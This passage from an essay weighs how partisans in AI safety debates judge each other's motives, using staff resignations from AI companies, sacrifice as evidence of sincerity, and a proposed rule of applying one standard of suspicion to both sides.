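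The discussion also shows why checkable claims should be treated separately. Ngo had written that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper that sped up AI development. Ngo withdrew the claim after readers supplied evidence about it, without anyone having to settle what Ngo or Amodei wanted.

### Acting against one's interest

People often answer a charge of self-interest by pointing to what the accused gave up. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value.

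This is a good answer to the accusation that Coxon exaggerated the power of AI to make himself rich from Anthropic's shares, because he would then have stayed until he owned some. But he may have had other interests. He still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which might fall if people took his warning seriously or rise if they mainly blamed Anthropic. His announcement also made him famous, with more than 115 million views by the time of the interview.

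The number of views is weak evidence of his motives, because he learned it only afterwards. A historian would need to know what he expected when he posted. Few of the researchers who had resigned with warnings before him reached such a large audience, so he had little reason to expect one. But he could have expected respect from people who already shared his fears.

Coxon also said in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. This is perhaps better evidence of his honesty, because someone who wanted only attention would have been tempted to leave it out.

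In the discussion with Ngo, Kulveit explains how dissenters can gain standing by joining a company and then leaving it. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then publicly criticised it. Kulveit agrees that Kokotajlo showed integrity, but points out that people listened to him because he had worked there. Someone with even better judgement might have refused to join, and nobody would have noticed. Kulveit adds that people pay attention to Ngo partly for the same reason. In the terms of the table, a public resignation moves a former employee some way from the second row towards the third, where warnings carry less weight.

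It is hard to say how far. Ngo says he deserves little credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because his team had dissolved. He thinks he deserves more for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, because he had less money and prestige at the time. Kulveit's point suggests looking for sacrifices that the person had no reason to think anyone would admire. People who quietly turned down a job at an AI company would be the best cases, though they would be the hardest to find.

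Even a real sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere. It is evidence that she didn't calculate what to say, but she could still be a sincere motivated reasoner, as Bengio says he was. Ngo makes a related point about a community he knows well, whose members often took large donations or a vegan diet as signs that a person was trustworthy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave away a great deal of money before a court convicted him of fraud.

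### One standard for both sides

Bloor required sociologists to be able to explain their own beliefs in the same way as everyone else's. Partisans can adopt a version of this rule. Before explaining an opponent's belief by an interest, a partisan should ask whether she would accept the same explanation of her own side's beliefs on the same amount of evidence.

Suppose a critic says that people at AI companies think alignment is going well because their salaries depend on it. Someone could equally say that people at organisations that warn of catastrophe think it is going badly because their donations depend on it. The critic will probably object that many of these people held their view before anybody donated anything, and that the donors chose them for it. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to company staff who were optimistic before they were hired, so the critic has to find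 out how many of the staff that describes.

The rule is just as inconvenient for the companies' defenders. Crozier's report links groups that warn about AI to money from Anthropic's allies. But Earle also describes how Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, attacked a congressional candidate supported by groups connected with Anthropic. Anyone who thinks funding is enough to explain the warnings should think the same of the attacks. In both cases, the funding shows that someone with an interest wanted people to hear a message, but not that the people who delivered it would otherwise have believed something else.

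One could also apply Wentworth's flinching model to theorists, and say that they avoid the tedious work of experimenting on real AI systems because they are good at mathematics and see no way to excel at anything else, and that if you argue them out of one justification they will find another. Wentworth would presumably want evidence for this, and the prosaic researchers he describes are equally entitled to ask for evidence of what he says about them.

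Applying the same standard to both sides can lead to different verdicts about them. A historian of the heart drugs who looked equally hard for money behind both methods would have found much more of it behind one. The standard only prevents partisans from treating suspicions about their opponents as proof while dismissing similar suspicions about their friends as insults.

She will find it hard to apply alone. Among Gilbert and Mulkay's biochemists, Beamish came closest to managing it. He said both camps thought the other was emotionally involved, and he suspected that Spencer found him as baffling as he found Spencer. But Beamish also said he could not see how Spencer could fail to accept that his own experiments were right. Pronin's work suggests why good intentions are not enough, since a partisan who looks for bias in her own motives will usually find none.

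Records help more. Ngo discovered how anxious he had once been to please OpenAI when he came across his old vote on a forum post, and he might never have remembered it otherwise. He recommends that people state publicly which beliefs a major decision depends on, and say so later if those beliefs turn out to be false or their reasons change. A researcher who joins a company because she expects it not to speed up the race could write that down on her first day, and a critic could write down what the company would have to do to prove him wrong, so that each could hold the other to what they wrote.
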